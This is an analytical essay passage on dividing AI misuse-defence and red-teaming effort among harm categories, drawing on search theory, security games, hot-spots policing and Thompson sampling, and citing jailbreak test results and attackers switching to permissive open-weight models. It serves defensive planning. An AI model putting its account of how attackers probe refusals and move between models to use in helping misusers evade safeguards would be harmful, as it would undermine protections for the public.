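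The exact split matters much less than avoiding the extremes. Giving A 30 weeks and B 10 leaves 18.3 million dollars of harm, while giving A 25 and B 15 leaves 18.7 million. A team that can't tell which of these splits is better risks only about 0.4 million dollars of additional harm by choosing the wrong one.

A larger budget should cover more categories. C starts to receive time once the budget passes 43.8 weeks, and D once it passes 92.1 weeks. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) proves that, for this kind of curve, the optimal plan spreads extra effort evenly over the places already searched. A small team should therefore concentrate its effort more than a large team facing the same harms, so advice that suits a start-up may be wrong for OpenAI.

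The same calculation can help check the total budget. At the best split, another week would prevent about $600,000 of harm, so if a week costs less than that, the team should be bigger. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains the Gordon-Loeb model, which sets a company's security budget in this way. The company keeps spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss.

### How the answer depends on the premises

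The best split for A, B, C and D depends on the harms being very unequal, on how quickly returns diminish, and on the first week of work achieving something. The next table changes one of these at a time and keeps the budget at 40 weeks.

| Change to the example | Even coverage | Everything on one category | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 27.8 | 18.1 (A and B) |
| Equal harms of 31.5 each | 46.4 | 95.1 | 46.4 (even) |
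| Returns diminish faster, exp(−x/4) | 10.3 | 26.0 | 3.3 (all four) |
| Returns diminish more slowly, exp(−x/40) | 98.1 | 62.8 | 62.8 (A only) |
| First 15 weeks in a category achieve nothing | 126.0 | 34.2 | 34.2 (A only) |

When harms and returns are equal across categories, even coverage is best, because moving weeks between categories cannot help. It stays close to the best split if the harms differ only a little. Each doubling of a category's harm gives it about seven more weeks, provided the budget is large enough to reach both categories. A category with 100 times the harm of another therefore gets 46 more weeks, far fewer than 100 times as many. Because returns diminish, being 100 times worse does not by itself justify giving a category nearly all the money, though arguments for concentration often assume it does.

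Spreading the budget works better when returns diminish faster. If three weeks of work halve the harm in a category, further work on A soon achieves little, and the best split is about 19, 13, 7 and 1 weeks. Even coverage then beats putting everything on A. If halving the harm takes 28 weeks, the best split puts the whole budget on A, because even after that, another week would still reduce harm most there.

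Categories can also differ in how well they respond to work. Hong gives an example with two equally likely places, where searching works twice as fast in one as in the other. At first, all the effort goes to the easier place. Once both are receiving effort, two-thirds of each further hour goes to the harder place, because it takes twice as much work there to get the same reduction. So the share of effort that should go to a hard-to-defend category may rise from little to the largest of any category as the team grows.

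The Gordon-Loeb model gives a similar result in dollars. *Investing in Cybersecurity* uses the example of an invented company with 20 sets of data, each worth between 20 and 100 million dollars. Two of the sets are worth 100 million each, but one has an 80% chance of a breach and the other has a 20% chance. The model assumes that spending reduces risk fastest for the most vulnerable data, so the first million dollars cuts the expected loss on the weaker set from 80 million to 10 million. After 3 million dollars, more spending on that set no longer pays for itself. The safer set gets 4 million, although its expected loss before any spending was only a quarter as large.

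A threshold is the strongest argument for concentration. Suppose the first 15 weeks in any category achieve nothing, perhaps because a half-built classifier blocks nothing, and returns then diminish as before. Splitting the 40 weeks evenly gives each category ten, which is below the threshold, so it prevents none of the 126 million dollars of harm. Defending both A and B would use 30 weeks just to reach the threshold in each, so the team does best to defend A alone. A lower threshold can also favor concentration. In this example, covering both A and B is still best with a threshold of six weeks, but with seven it is better to put everything on A.

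The rule of equal marginal returns also fails here. The first week of work in a new category prevents no harm, so a team that judged only the next week's work would never start. It has to compare whole projects, such as 15 weeks to build a classifier plus 10 to improve it. The same applies to red-teaming when a serious attack takes weeks of expert work to find.

De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, an early extension of the naval theory, considered the exponential curve of diminishing returns fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks to it elsewhere. For language models, the nearest evidence concerns repeated attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed number of queries among problems in coding, mathematics and reasoning. Repeated attempts at the same problem bring fewer and fewer new solutions. With all four models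 tested, a procedure that moves to another problem after every attempt, and drops each problem once it is solved, found more solutions for the same budget. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) found something similar for harmful requests. With about 8,000 attempts, ten tries on each of 800 requests gave the most accurate estimate of risk of the splits tested.

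These results favour breadth, but only for repeated, cheap automated attempts. They do not measure what a virologist achieves in the tenth week of work on one category, where skill and knowledge may build up. It is also hard to predict where effort will be most productive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tried to forecast whether a red team should use its computing power on a cheap model or a better, more expensive one to write its attacks. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 54% of the time. The choice was between only two models, and early results from both were already available.

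Companies have the same trouble with ordinary security. The University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), an account of recent work on the Gordon-Loeb model, lists the chance of a breach, the size of the loss and the productivity of spending among the things firms struggle to estimate. The argument over AI misuse has mostly concerned the first two. The shape of the return curve matters as much, and a developer could learn something about it by checking its records for how many serious failures each successive week of testing found.

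### The cost of a wrong ranking

The best split is only best if the harms are right. Suppose the team still believes that A, B, C and D have harms of 100, 20, 5 and 1, but two of the figures belong the other way round. It acts on its belief, and the harm that remains (in millions of dollars) depends on the truth:

| True situation | Even coverage | Everything on A | A and B, 28 and 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
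| The ranking is right | 46.4 | 27.8 | 18.1 |
| A and B are swapped | 46.4 | 106.4 | 37.5 |
| A and C are swapped | 46.4 | 121.1 | 107.4 |
| A and D are swapped | 46.4 | 125.0 | 111.1 |

Even coverage leads to 28 million dollars more harm if the team's ranking is right, but prevents 61 million if the worst category is really C. If the team has only confused first place with second, the split between A and B still beats even coverage, because it put 12 weeks into B. Putting everything on A gives no protection against that mistake. Even coverage therefore does better than the split only when the ranking is wrong about which categories belong near the top.

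If a team sees only two possibilities, that its ranking is correct or that A and C are swapped, even coverage does better than its original split when the chance of a swap is above about 32%. But the team can do better than either by averaging the possible harms and solving the problem again, which works because residual harm is proportional to H. With a 30% chance of a swap, the averages are 71.5 for A, 20 for B, 33.5 for C and 1 for D, and the best split is about 20, 7, 13 and 0 weeks. This split leaves 25.4 million dollars of harm if the ranking was right and 39.8 million if it was wrong, in both cases less than even coverage would leave.

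This is a fairly strong reply to people who go from "we don't know the probabilities" to "treat every category alike". Doubt about a ranking should make the split more even, but only between the categories whose ranking is in doubt. The weakness is that if D is actually the dangerous category, the averaged plan leaves 111 million dollars of harm, because the team never considered that possibility.

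Under the averaging method, arguments about probabilities matter most to developers with small budgets. The pandemic and the frauds compared earlier each had an expected harm of 100 million dollars a year, so with the return curve used here, a team should split forty weeks equally between them. If the pandemic is really ten times more likely than estimated, it should get 31.5 of those weeks, and if it is ten times less likely, 8.5. Its share could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 79%. With 400 weeks, the same uncertainty moves the share only between 47% and 53%.

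Search planners have a similar problem, since a plan built on a probability map is best only according to that map. Hong gives examples in which the target is where the map rates it most likely to be, yet another plan is more likely to have found it at every moment because that plan puts even more effort there. Hong also proves that the chance of success still approaches 100% as the search continues, as long as the map gave the target's true location a nonzero probability. This guarantee does little to help a team that needs results quickly. In the four-category example with A and D swapped, the team would still have $6.9 million of harm left after 200 weeks, compared with $0.8 million under even coverage.

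Real risk rankings are usually vague or incomplete, but seldom reversed. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* modelled visits to farms that might have undetected infections after an epidemic. With perfect information about each farm's risk, inspectors who started with the riskiest farms needed 184 visits to have a 95% chance of detecting the disease, compared with 945 for inspectors who chose farms at random. Targeting was still more efficient when inspectors knew the risk status of only 20% of the farms.

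A ranking of AI misuse may be less useful than one of farms, because veterinarians can learn from past epidemics and inspecting one farm doesn't make its neighbour risky. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) offers some support for ranking attacks by past results. When the number of attempts was limited, an attack's earlier success rate was a strong guide to what to try first. The ranking became outdated when the defences changed, and results from new tests were needed to correct it. But attack success is easy to observe, and both this study and the farm study ranked things that people had seen happen many times, which nobody can do for an engineered pandemic.

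### Repeated checks without memory

The forty-week team keeps track of what it has done, but some checks are made without such a record. For example, an airport security officer may pick passengers for a closer search without knowing who was searched last week. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), the computer scientist William Press asked how often such an officer should pick people who look more suspicious.

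The same question applies to testing. Suppose a model has one serious failure, in one of four categories. Before testing, the team assigns the categories prior probabilities of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The team picks a category at random for each test, and the test always finds the failure if it is there. If the team picks the failure's category with probability q, finding the failure takes 1/q tests on average. The overall average is the sum of p/q over the four categories, where p is each category's prior probability.

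With even sampling, every q is 0.25, and the average is 4 tests. Sampling in proportion to the priors makes every p/q equal to 1, so the average is again 4, and using the priors has gained nothing. The team finds the failure sooner when it is in the likeliest category, but when it is elsewhere, the team wastes many tests on that category, and the losses exactly cancel the gains.

A small increase in q shortens the average search by p/q² times the increase. The best sampling rates make this marginal return equal in every category, which means q is proportional to the square root of p, so a category with 16 times the prior of another gets only four times the tests. The square roots here are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1.8, so the team should pick the categories with probabilities of 44%, 22%, 22% and 11%. The average search then falls to 1.8², or 3.24 tests.

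Remembering past tests helps far more, because a team that keeps a log can check each category once, in order of probability, and needs an average of 1.6 tests. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, compared 16 kinds of search, which differ in whether the inspectors can choose the order, recognise the target for certain, avoid repeats and remember results. They suggest that investigators try to change their working conditions to allow a faster method. A red team could do this simply by keeping a shared record of what everyone has tried.

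A log helps less when tests are unreliable, because a model's answers vary and one clean test doesn't rule out a failure in a category. If each test has a 50% chance of revealing the failure, square-root sampling needs 6.48 tests on average, while the best ordered search, which must return to categories it has already checked, needs 4.76. Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that when reliability differs between categories, sampling should be proportional to the square root of p/s, where s is the chance that a test recognises the failure. A category where tests work only a quarter of the time gets twice as many tests as an equally likely one where they always work.

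Square-root sampling is a poor choice when there is only one chance to stop someone. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that an airport has to catch a bomber before the flight, so the average number of checks needed to catch him eventually is irrelevant. Meng's example has 880 passengers, one of whom is a terrorist, and enough staff to search 220. Forty passengers have a 1% chance each of being the terrorist, 200 have a 0.25% chance each, and the other 640 have a chance of about 0.016% each. The terrorist gets through 15% of the time if staff search the 220 most suspicious passengers, 33.75% of the time under square-root sampling, and 75% of the time if every passenger is equally likely to be searched.

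Meng proves that if the terrorist has to pass many such checks, the best plan moves towards even sampling, because the main danger becomes a terrorist in the large group that officers rarely search. On Meng's figures, even sampling overtakes square-root sampling by the fifteenth round.

Press's rule therefore fits AI testing best when the same failure can persist for a long time and testers keep little record of what they have checked. Random reviews of live conversations sometimes meet these conditions, if reviewers don't record which users or methods they have already examined. Frequent model updates have much the same effect as poor records, because they make old results doubtful. The rule fits badly when a red team keeps good records, and it fits a one-off catastrophic attack worst of all. It also assumes that testers are looking for exactly one failure and that the priors are right.

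Press counts tests and ignores how bad the failure is. If every test that misses the failure allows further damage, and the amount varies by category, the same derivation makes sampling proportional to the square root of probability times damage. For harms of 100, 20, 5 and 1, the shares are 56%, 25%, 13% and 6%, whereas the forty-week team gave 70% to A, 30% to B and nothing to the others. That team stops when its budget runs out, so it can leave D untested. A team that must keep testing until it finds the failure has to test D too, because otherwise it would search forever if the failure were there.

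## What changes when attackers react to the defence

The rule of equal marginal returns assumes that attackers keep attempting the same things whatever the developer does. That assumption fits accidents, and perhaps users who ask for something harmful on impulse. But a criminal who wants money may try several kinds of request, notice which ones the model refuses, and carry on with the others. The developer then has to consider which kinds of request its defences will push attackers towards, as well as how much harm those defences prevent.

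### The security game

Game theorists model this problem as a Stackelberg security game. A defender first divides a limited number of guards among a set of targets. An attacker observes this allocation and picks one target. If the defender randomises the allocation, the attacker can learn the probabilities by watching for a while, but not where the guards will be on a particular day.

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, give each target t four payoffs. An attack on t is worth Dᶜ(t) to the defender if guards cover the target and Dᵘ(t) if they don't. The attacker's payoffs are Aᶜ(t) and Aᵘ(t). Coverage never makes the defender worse off or the attacker better off, so Dᶜ(t) ≥ Dᵘ(t) and Aᵘ(t) ≥ Aᶜ(t). If guards cover t with probability c, the attacker can expect

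c × Aᶜ(t) + (1 − c) × Aᵘ(t)

and attacks wherever this is highest.

Suppose a developer has one team of specialists, who can watch either biology or fraud each day. An unwatched attack is worth 8 to the attacker in biology and 4 in fraud, and the attacker loses 2 if caught in either area. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the team always watches biology, the attacker chooses fraud and gains 4. If the team tosses a coin each morning, an attack is worth 3 on average in biology and only 1 in fraud, so the attacker chooses biology. The team does best by choosing at random each day, with a 5/8 chance of watching biology. Both attacks are then worth 1.75 on average, and any change to the odds would make one of them worth more.

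Kim and colleagues propose allocating evaluators in this way. The targets are domains such as coding, medicine and law, and the guards are human experts, weaker language models or teams of AI agents. Mistakes may be common but minor in coding, and rarer but more dangerous in medicine, so an hour of review can reduce harm more in one domain than in another. The organisation solves the game to work out how much review to give each domain and how to randomise it. The reviewers then attack the model in their assigned domain with ordinary red-teaming methods, and the organisation can repeat the exercise after release.

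This short proposal includes no experiment, and Kim and colleagues admit several difficulties. Someone has to estimate the payoffs, which should reflect rare disasters and not just average error. Experts, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and no common framework yet covers all of them. Many tasks combine several steps, so it is unclear what counts as one target. Records of past jailbreaks are limited evidence of what attackers will do next, especially since both models and attackers keep changing.

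The game also fits only if "coverage" means protection, which hours of testing measure only roughly. Attackers see which requests the finished model refuses, not the red team's timetable, so a weakness that testers found but nobody repaired looks the same to them as one that nobody found. The assumption that attackers can observe the defence is more realistic, because anyone with an account can probe a chatbot.

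### Equal residual harm

A developer can divide weeks of work more finely than it can divide a team of specialists. Suppose it has 40 weeks to divide between two categories of misuse, A and B. Without any defence, an attack would cause 100 million dollars of harm in A and 20 million in B. After x weeks of work on a category, the share of harm that remains is exp(−0.05x) in A and exp(−0.2x) in B, so halving the harm takes about 14 weeks in A and three and a half in B.

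If one attack of each kind happens every year regardless of the defence, the developer should minimise total harm. The marginal returns are equal when A gets 32.9 weeks and B gets 7.1.

Now suppose there is one attacker, who sees how much harm is still possible in each category and attacks where it is greater. The attacker's gain equals the developer's loss. The developer should then make the larger of the two residual harms as small as possible, which means making them equal:

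100 exp(−0.05x) = 20 exp(−0.2(40 − x))

The solution is 38.4 weeks for A and 1.6 for B. All harms in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Weeks on A and B | Left in A | Left in B | Loss if both attacks happen | Loss from a reacting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 (even) | 36.8 | 0.4 | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| 40 and 0 (everything on A) | 13.5 | 20.0 | 33.5 | 20.0 |
| 32.9 and 7.1 (best against chance) | 19.3 | 4.8 | 24.1 | 19.3 |
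| 38.4 and 1.6 (best against a reacting attacker) | 14.6 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 14.6 |

Work on B is quick, so a developer facing chance events spends seven weeks there. An attacker who reacts to the defence would prefer A after the first few days of that work, so the rest of it makes no difference. Moving five and a half weeks from B to A lowers the attacker's best option from $19.3 million to $14.6 million.

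In this example, even coverage is the worst of the four policies against an adaptive attacker, although people often cite such attackers as a reason to spread effort evenly. The best policy gives A 96% of the budget instead of 82%. The best defence against an adaptive attacker equalises residual harm across the categories worth attacking, which can require very unequal effort.

An attacker's reaction can also push effort towards the smaller category. If A were quicker to defend than B, the best split would be 20 weeks each against chance events, but 14.4 for A and 25.6 for B against a reacting attacker. In both versions, the reaction moves effort towards the category where work is slower. When both categories respond equally fast, the best split stays the same, because it already leaves equal harm in each, as the earlier team's split of 28 and 12 weeks did.

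Levelling the harms also depends on good estimates. If an undefended attack on B would actually cost 40 million dollars, the 38.4-week plan leaves 29.3 million of harm there, and the attacker will choose B. Under the plan designed for chance events, the loss would then be only 19.3 million.

### Strategic threats and chance threats

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares defence against chance events with defence against an adversary. It assumes linear returns, where each unit of spending removes the same amount of damage until none is left. A defender facing chance events should focus on the sites where a unit of spending does the most good. A defender facing an adversary should spread its resources to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally.

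*Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives a formula for the adversarial solution. If an attack on an undefended site causes damage *b*, and each unit of spending reduces that damage by *a*, the site gets (*b* − θ)/*a* units when *b* is above θ and nothing otherwise. Here θ is the level of damage, common to all funded sites, at which the budget runs out.

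Suppose attacks in three categories would cost 100, 80 and 70 million dollars, and each week of work on a category cuts that cost by 4, 2 and 2 million respectively. The developer has 25 weeks. If the three attacks are equally likely however it divides the time, it should spend all 25 weeks on the first category, which leaves costs of 0, 80 and 70 million. An adversary would then attack the second category, at a cost of 80 million. Against an adversary, the best plan is to spend 10, 10 and 5 weeks on the three categories, which leaves a cost of 60 million in each.

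The attacker's reaction makes the best plan much more even here, whereas it made the plan more lopsided in the example with A and B, because the return curves differ. A developer facing chance events already has a reason to spread its effort when returns diminish, as they do with A and B, but not when they are linear, as they are here. In both cases, a developer facing an attacker who reacts has to reduce the highest remaining harm.

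This distinction matters for Kim and colleagues' proposal, in which the adversary can represent either a real attacker or uncertainty about where the model will fail. If failures are really due to chance, planning for an adversary protects against the worst case but allows more total harm. In the example with A and B, the total is 29.3 million dollars instead of 24.1 million.

The best plan also depends on how many attacks the attacker can make. An attacker able to strike both A and B causes the harm from both, so the plan for chance events is again the best one. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard models usually give the attacker one target and a fixed capacity, which is seldom realistic for cyberattacks. The paper presents a method that learns which defence to use while the number,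 type and strength of attackers change. The average gap between this method and the best fixed defence chosen in hindsight shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so 100 times as many rounds cut it tenfold. The method requires the defender to see at least the combined result of each round's attacks, but an AI developer may never hear about the misuse it failed to stop.

A defender with several kinds of resource may have to take some away from a site as its budget grows. The 2012 paper by Golany and colleagues proves that this is never necessary with a single resource. Suppose two categories have harms of 2 and 1 million dollars. A team of experts can remove 1 million from the first or 0.6 million from the second, and a unit of computing power can remove 0.8 million from the first or 0.2 million from the second. With only the experts, the developer should assign them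 to the first category, leaving 1 million in each. When it buys two units of computing power, it should use both on the first category and move the experts to the second, which leaves 0.4 million in each. If the experts stay on the first category, the best it can do is leave 0.68 million in each.

Attackers may not value targets as the defender does. Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) proves that a defender who moves first should minimise the attacker's best payoff even when the attacker's gain differs from the defender's loss. If several targets are then equally attractive to the attacker, the attacker strikes the one that harms the defender least. Otherwise, the defender could give the more harmful target slightly more protection, and the attacker would choose another.

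Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) also analyses defences that protect every site at once, such as border control and intelligence work. For an AI developer, account bans might similarly protect against every category of misuse. In the example with A and B, a shared safeguard that takes 5 of the 40 weeks is worth building if it reduces the harm in both categories by more than about 18%. The paper also covers threats that are partly strategic and partly natural, such as disease, where a defence against bioterrorism may also help in an ordinary outbreak.

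### When the defender does not know what attackers want

Powell's 2009 rule requires the defender to know the attacker's payoffs. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) drops this assumption. In its model, the attacker chooses the target with the highest expected payoff, which is the value of success to the attacker multiplied by the chance of success. The defender can change that chance but can only guess at the value.

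Bier (2005), an earlier summary of this work, argues that real defenders hedge because of such doubt. Nobody would advise the United States to spend its whole security budget on smallpox, however deadly an attack might be, because terrorists might lack access to the virus or might fear infecting their own communities.

How much to hedge depends on how unsure the defender is of the attacker's goal. Suppose the attacker in the example with A and B might want only B. If the chance of this is below 20%, the split that leaves equal harm is still the best. Above 20%, weeks should start moving to B, and at 50% the best split is 32.9 and 7.1 weeks, the same as for chance events.

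Even under uncertainty, the defender need not protect everything. Bier and colleagues find that it is sometimes best to leave a target undefended, and that better protection can do harm. Suppose extortionists expect the same ransom from a hospital as from an online shop, but a successful attack costs the public $100 million at the hospital and $10 million at the shop. Attacks succeed 50% of the time at the hospital and 60% at the shop, so the extortionists choose the shop, and the expected loss is $6 million. If the shop cuts their chance of success to 10%, they choose the hospital and the expected loss rises to $50 million, so the shop's new defences would be a mistake even if they were free.

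A developer could make a similar error by blocking a minor kind of misuse so well that the people attempting it turn to a worse one. This is a reason to look at categories together, though the error is possible only if the same people would consider both kinds of misuse.

In Bier's model, owners who protect their own targets separately tend to spend too much on defence, because each benefits from pushing attacks onto someone else. Similarly, an attacker refused by one AI company's model may turn to another's. But AI companies may instead spend too little, because most of the harm from AI misuse falls on people outside the company, whereas the owners in Bier's model bear the damage from attacks on their own property.

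Bier is especially pessimistic about defending large numbers of similar targets. Suppose 1,000 equally attractive targets suffer a total of one successful attack a year, costing 1 million dollars. Halving the attacker's chance of success at one target saves an average of 500 dollars a year. If protecting each target costs more than that, the defender should protect none of them. The defender does better to concentrate on a few targets that stand out, or to make every attack more costly for the attacker. A cheap classifier that runs on all requests may avoid this problem, but assigning a specialist to each of several hundred kinds of misuse would not.

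Raising the attacker's costs can also make a good split more valuable. Suppose an attack on either A or B costs 15 million dollars to mount. If the developer leaves 14.6 million dollars of harm in each, neither attack is worthwhile. If the developer instead uses the split for chance events, attacking A is still worth 19.3 million dollars to the attacker, who goes ahead.

### Why random schedules help

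When a defender can divide its resources finely and each additional unit achieves less than the one before, Bier finds that the defender doesn't need to randomize. It may as well announce its plan, because attackers who see that the most valuable targets are well protected will choose less damaging ones. But Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, warns that strengthening a weak site, though it reduces the damage from an attack there, may also reveal that the site is weak.

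Secrecy is more useful because a guard can't be split between targets. Bier gives the example of air marshals, armed officers who travel on passenger flights. If there are enough marshals for one flight in three, a fixed list would let hijackers pick an unguarded flight every time. With a random list, any flight they pick has a one-in-three chance of carrying a marshal.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport had this problem with road checkpoints and dog patrols, and they could not watch every road and terminal. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that the police began using for checkpoints in August 2007 and for dogs that November. Officers and researchers estimate how much harm an attack at each place would do and how likely each type of adversary is, from petty criminals to serious terrorists. ARMOR then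 works out how each type would respond to different probabilities of checking each place, finds the probabilities that give the police the best expected result, and uses them to draw a random schedule. Places where an attack could kill people get more frequent checks. Officers can change the schedule, and ARMOR warns them if a change might weaken it.

Pita and colleagues also give a small example in which the defender gains by committing to a plan first. The defender's payoff is 2 if both sides choose at the same time. It rises to 3.5 if the defender commits to tossing a coin between its two moves, because this changes the attacker's best reply.

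Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) reports that ARMOR was still in use that year and that the Coast Guard was using a related system in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston. Milind Tambe, one of the researchers behind these systems, said they had been successful. It is hard to tell how many attacks they prevented, because a particular airport would probably go years without an attack under any schedule. Kim and colleagues, who include Tambe, credit such games with saving the US government more than 100 million dollars, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks were prevented. Pita and colleagues promise only the best use of a fixed number of officers, provided the estimated payoffs are accurate.

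An AI developer could use the same method to decide which categories its specialists review each day. The method is less useful for a classifier that already checks every request, because its schedule has no gaps to hide from attackers.

### Whether criminals move when police concentrate

The best evidence on displacement comes from hot-spots policing, in which police concentrate on the small places where crime is most common, such as a single block or street corner. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests, 62 of which showed noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Where researchers also measured the surrounding areas, crime there was more likely to fall than to rise, although critics had expected offenders to move around the corner. A plausible reason is that offenders don't know exactly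 where the extra patrols end.

The average effect of hot-spots policing on crime was 0.132 standard deviations (0.109 in randomised trials and 0.171 in other studies), which is small by the usual conventions. *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* (Braga and Weisburd, 2020) argues that this measure is unsuitable for crime counts because it depends on how researchers convert the counts into rates. The paper recalculates 60 of the tests by comparing the percentage change in crime at treated and untreated places. On that measure, hot-spots policing reduced crime by 16%, about twice what the older measure implied.

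Not all the results are favourable. Braga and colleagues mention recent studies that found no effect, an increase in crime, or modest displacement. Braga and Weisburd also report an unpublished review of 19 randomised trials that found an average effect of only about 0.05 standard deviations.

The studies of hot-spot policing are good evidence that it does not automatically displace crime, but they are weaker evidence about AI misuse. They mostly looked for displacement close to the hot spots, so they could miss a burglar who moved across the city or took up online fraud. A drug seller who changes streets also has to find new customers, whereas someone whose chatbot refuses a request can open another chatbot in seconds. Changing to a different kind of misuse takes more effort, so the policing evidence is probably a better guide to that.

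### When groups respond differently

Concentration can also fail when no attacker switches to a less closely watched category. In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that police profiling can increase total crime if the group the police focus on responds less to enforcement than others do. Suppose one group commits 600 offences a year and another commits 400. Police shift their attention to the first group, whose offences fall by 5% to 570. The second group notices that it is being policed less, and its offences rise by 20% to 480. Total offences rise from 1,000 to 1,050, although the police may be catching more offenders per search than before.

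People who misuse AI may differ in how easily they are deterred. A determined group trying to make a biological weapon might keep going after hundreds of refusals, while many casual fraudsters might give up after one warning. An hour of defensive work on fraud could then deter many more people than an hour on biological weapons.

But the example counts every offence equally. If each of the first group's offences did ten times as much damage as each of the second group's, total damage would fall by about 3% even though the number of offences rose. Harcourt's argument is also mainly about deterrence, but a safeguard can stop people it doesn't deter. A classifier that withholds instructions for making a toxin works on a fanatic as well as on a curious teenager, provided neither can get round it. The argument is therefore stronger against concentrating account bans and investigations than against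 concentrating technical blocks.

### Switching to another model

Open-weight models give misusers the clearest way to avoid a company's defences. Their developers publish the model files, so people can run the models on their own computers, where no company can watch them or close their accounts. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests that Scale AI ran on six models in September 2026. The testers sent each model 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

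The most permissive model, an open-weight one, gave such an answer to 44% of the prompts (about 810). All the closed frontier models stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. Oathout and colleagues conclude that attackers refused by a closed model will turn to a more permissive one.

The tests show that attackers have this option, but they don't measure how many take it. They used single messages, and a persistent attacker might get much more out of a closed model over a long conversation. A model that doesn't refuse also may not give the best help. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group backed by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. The group could presumably have run an open-weight model but chose a closed one, which suggests that attackers weigh the quality of the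 help against the difficulty of getting it.

An outside option of this kind limits what a developer can achieve. Suppose an open-weight model lets the attacker in the earlier example cause 30 million dollars of harm in A, whatever the developer does. The developer needs about 24 weeks to reduce the harm this attacker can cause in A with its own model to that level. Any more work on A only sends the attacker to the open-weight model, and defending B doesn't affect this attacker, who could cause at most 20 million dollars of harm there. The remaining 16 weeks are better spent on people who would misuse the developer's model in some other way.

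This is an argument for concentrating on dangerous abilities that the developer's model has and freely available models lack. Developers should use it only after testing whether the freely available models give comparable help, and should test again whenever those models or their own change.

### Switching to another category

Misusers will switch to another category of misuse only if it can also give them what they want. A ransomware gang wants money, which it could also get from fraud, and a group that wants to kill many people might consider both chemical and biological weapons. But a man who wants a fake nude picture of a colleague gains nothing from a model that will write malicious code, and a spy agency after a particular company's designs has little use for invoice fraud.

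Misusers also need the skills, equipment and contacts for the new activity, unless the model can make up for what they lack. They have to find out that the new category is less well defended, which is easy when a few requests will reveal it. And they must prefer switching to every way of continuing the old activity, including using another model, using a stolen account or working without AI.

This last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose a gang can make 100,000 dollars a month from ransomware with a closed model's help, until new safeguards reduce this to 20,000. It could make 70,000 from ransomware with an open-weight model, or 50,000 from fraud with the closed model. The gang will change models and stay in ransomware. It would turn to fraud only if ransomware with the open-weight model brought in less than 50,000. As open-weight models improve, attackers therefore become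 more likely to switch models instead of switching categories.

Probably only some categories share attackers, so a developer shouldn't apply one rule to all of them. Among categories with the same attackers, such as ransomware and fraud, it should try to keep any one from being much more rewarding to attack than the rest. Between groups that share few attackers, such as financial crime and sexual images, the rule of equal marginal returns is still a good approximation. Developers could check these groupings by looking at what users ask for after a refusal, although their records won't show what users do after switching to another model.

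## Directed and evenly spread red-teaming compared

A red team can adapt its plan as it goes by testing a little everywhere, seeing where the model fails, and running the remaining trials there. In each of two papers from September 2026, this approach found more failures in language models than less flexible methods did. It is less clear whether it found more of the failures that a developer should worry about.

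### Thompson sampling

Both papers use Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson described in 1933 for choosing between options whose success rates are unknown. Suppose a team is testing an AI agent that handles airline bookings. For each test scenario, such as cancelling a ticket, the team keeps a probability curve for how often the agent fails. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw one random number from each scenario's curve, so that likely failure rates come up more often than unlikely ones.
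2. Multiply each number by the scenario's impact score, which says how bad a failure there would be.
3. Run the scenario with the largest product.
4. Record whether the agent failed, and update that scenario's curve.

The usual curve is the beta distribution. Before a scenario is tested, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the average is one half. After f failures in n trials, the curve is Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), with an average of (f + 1)/(n + 2).

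| Scenario | Impact | Failures so far | Average of curve | Number drawn | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a booking | 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cancel a ticket | 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 1.40 |
| Change a seat | 3 | Untested | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.80 |

The team tests the seat change in this round. The average for that scenario rises to 0.67 if the agent fails and falls to 0.33 if it passes.

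The random draws stop the team from giving up on a scenario too early. An untested scenario has a 70% chance of drawing a number above 0.3. After ten trials without a failure, that chance falls to about 2%, so the team rarely returns to it unless its impact score is high.

### An experiment with airline bookings

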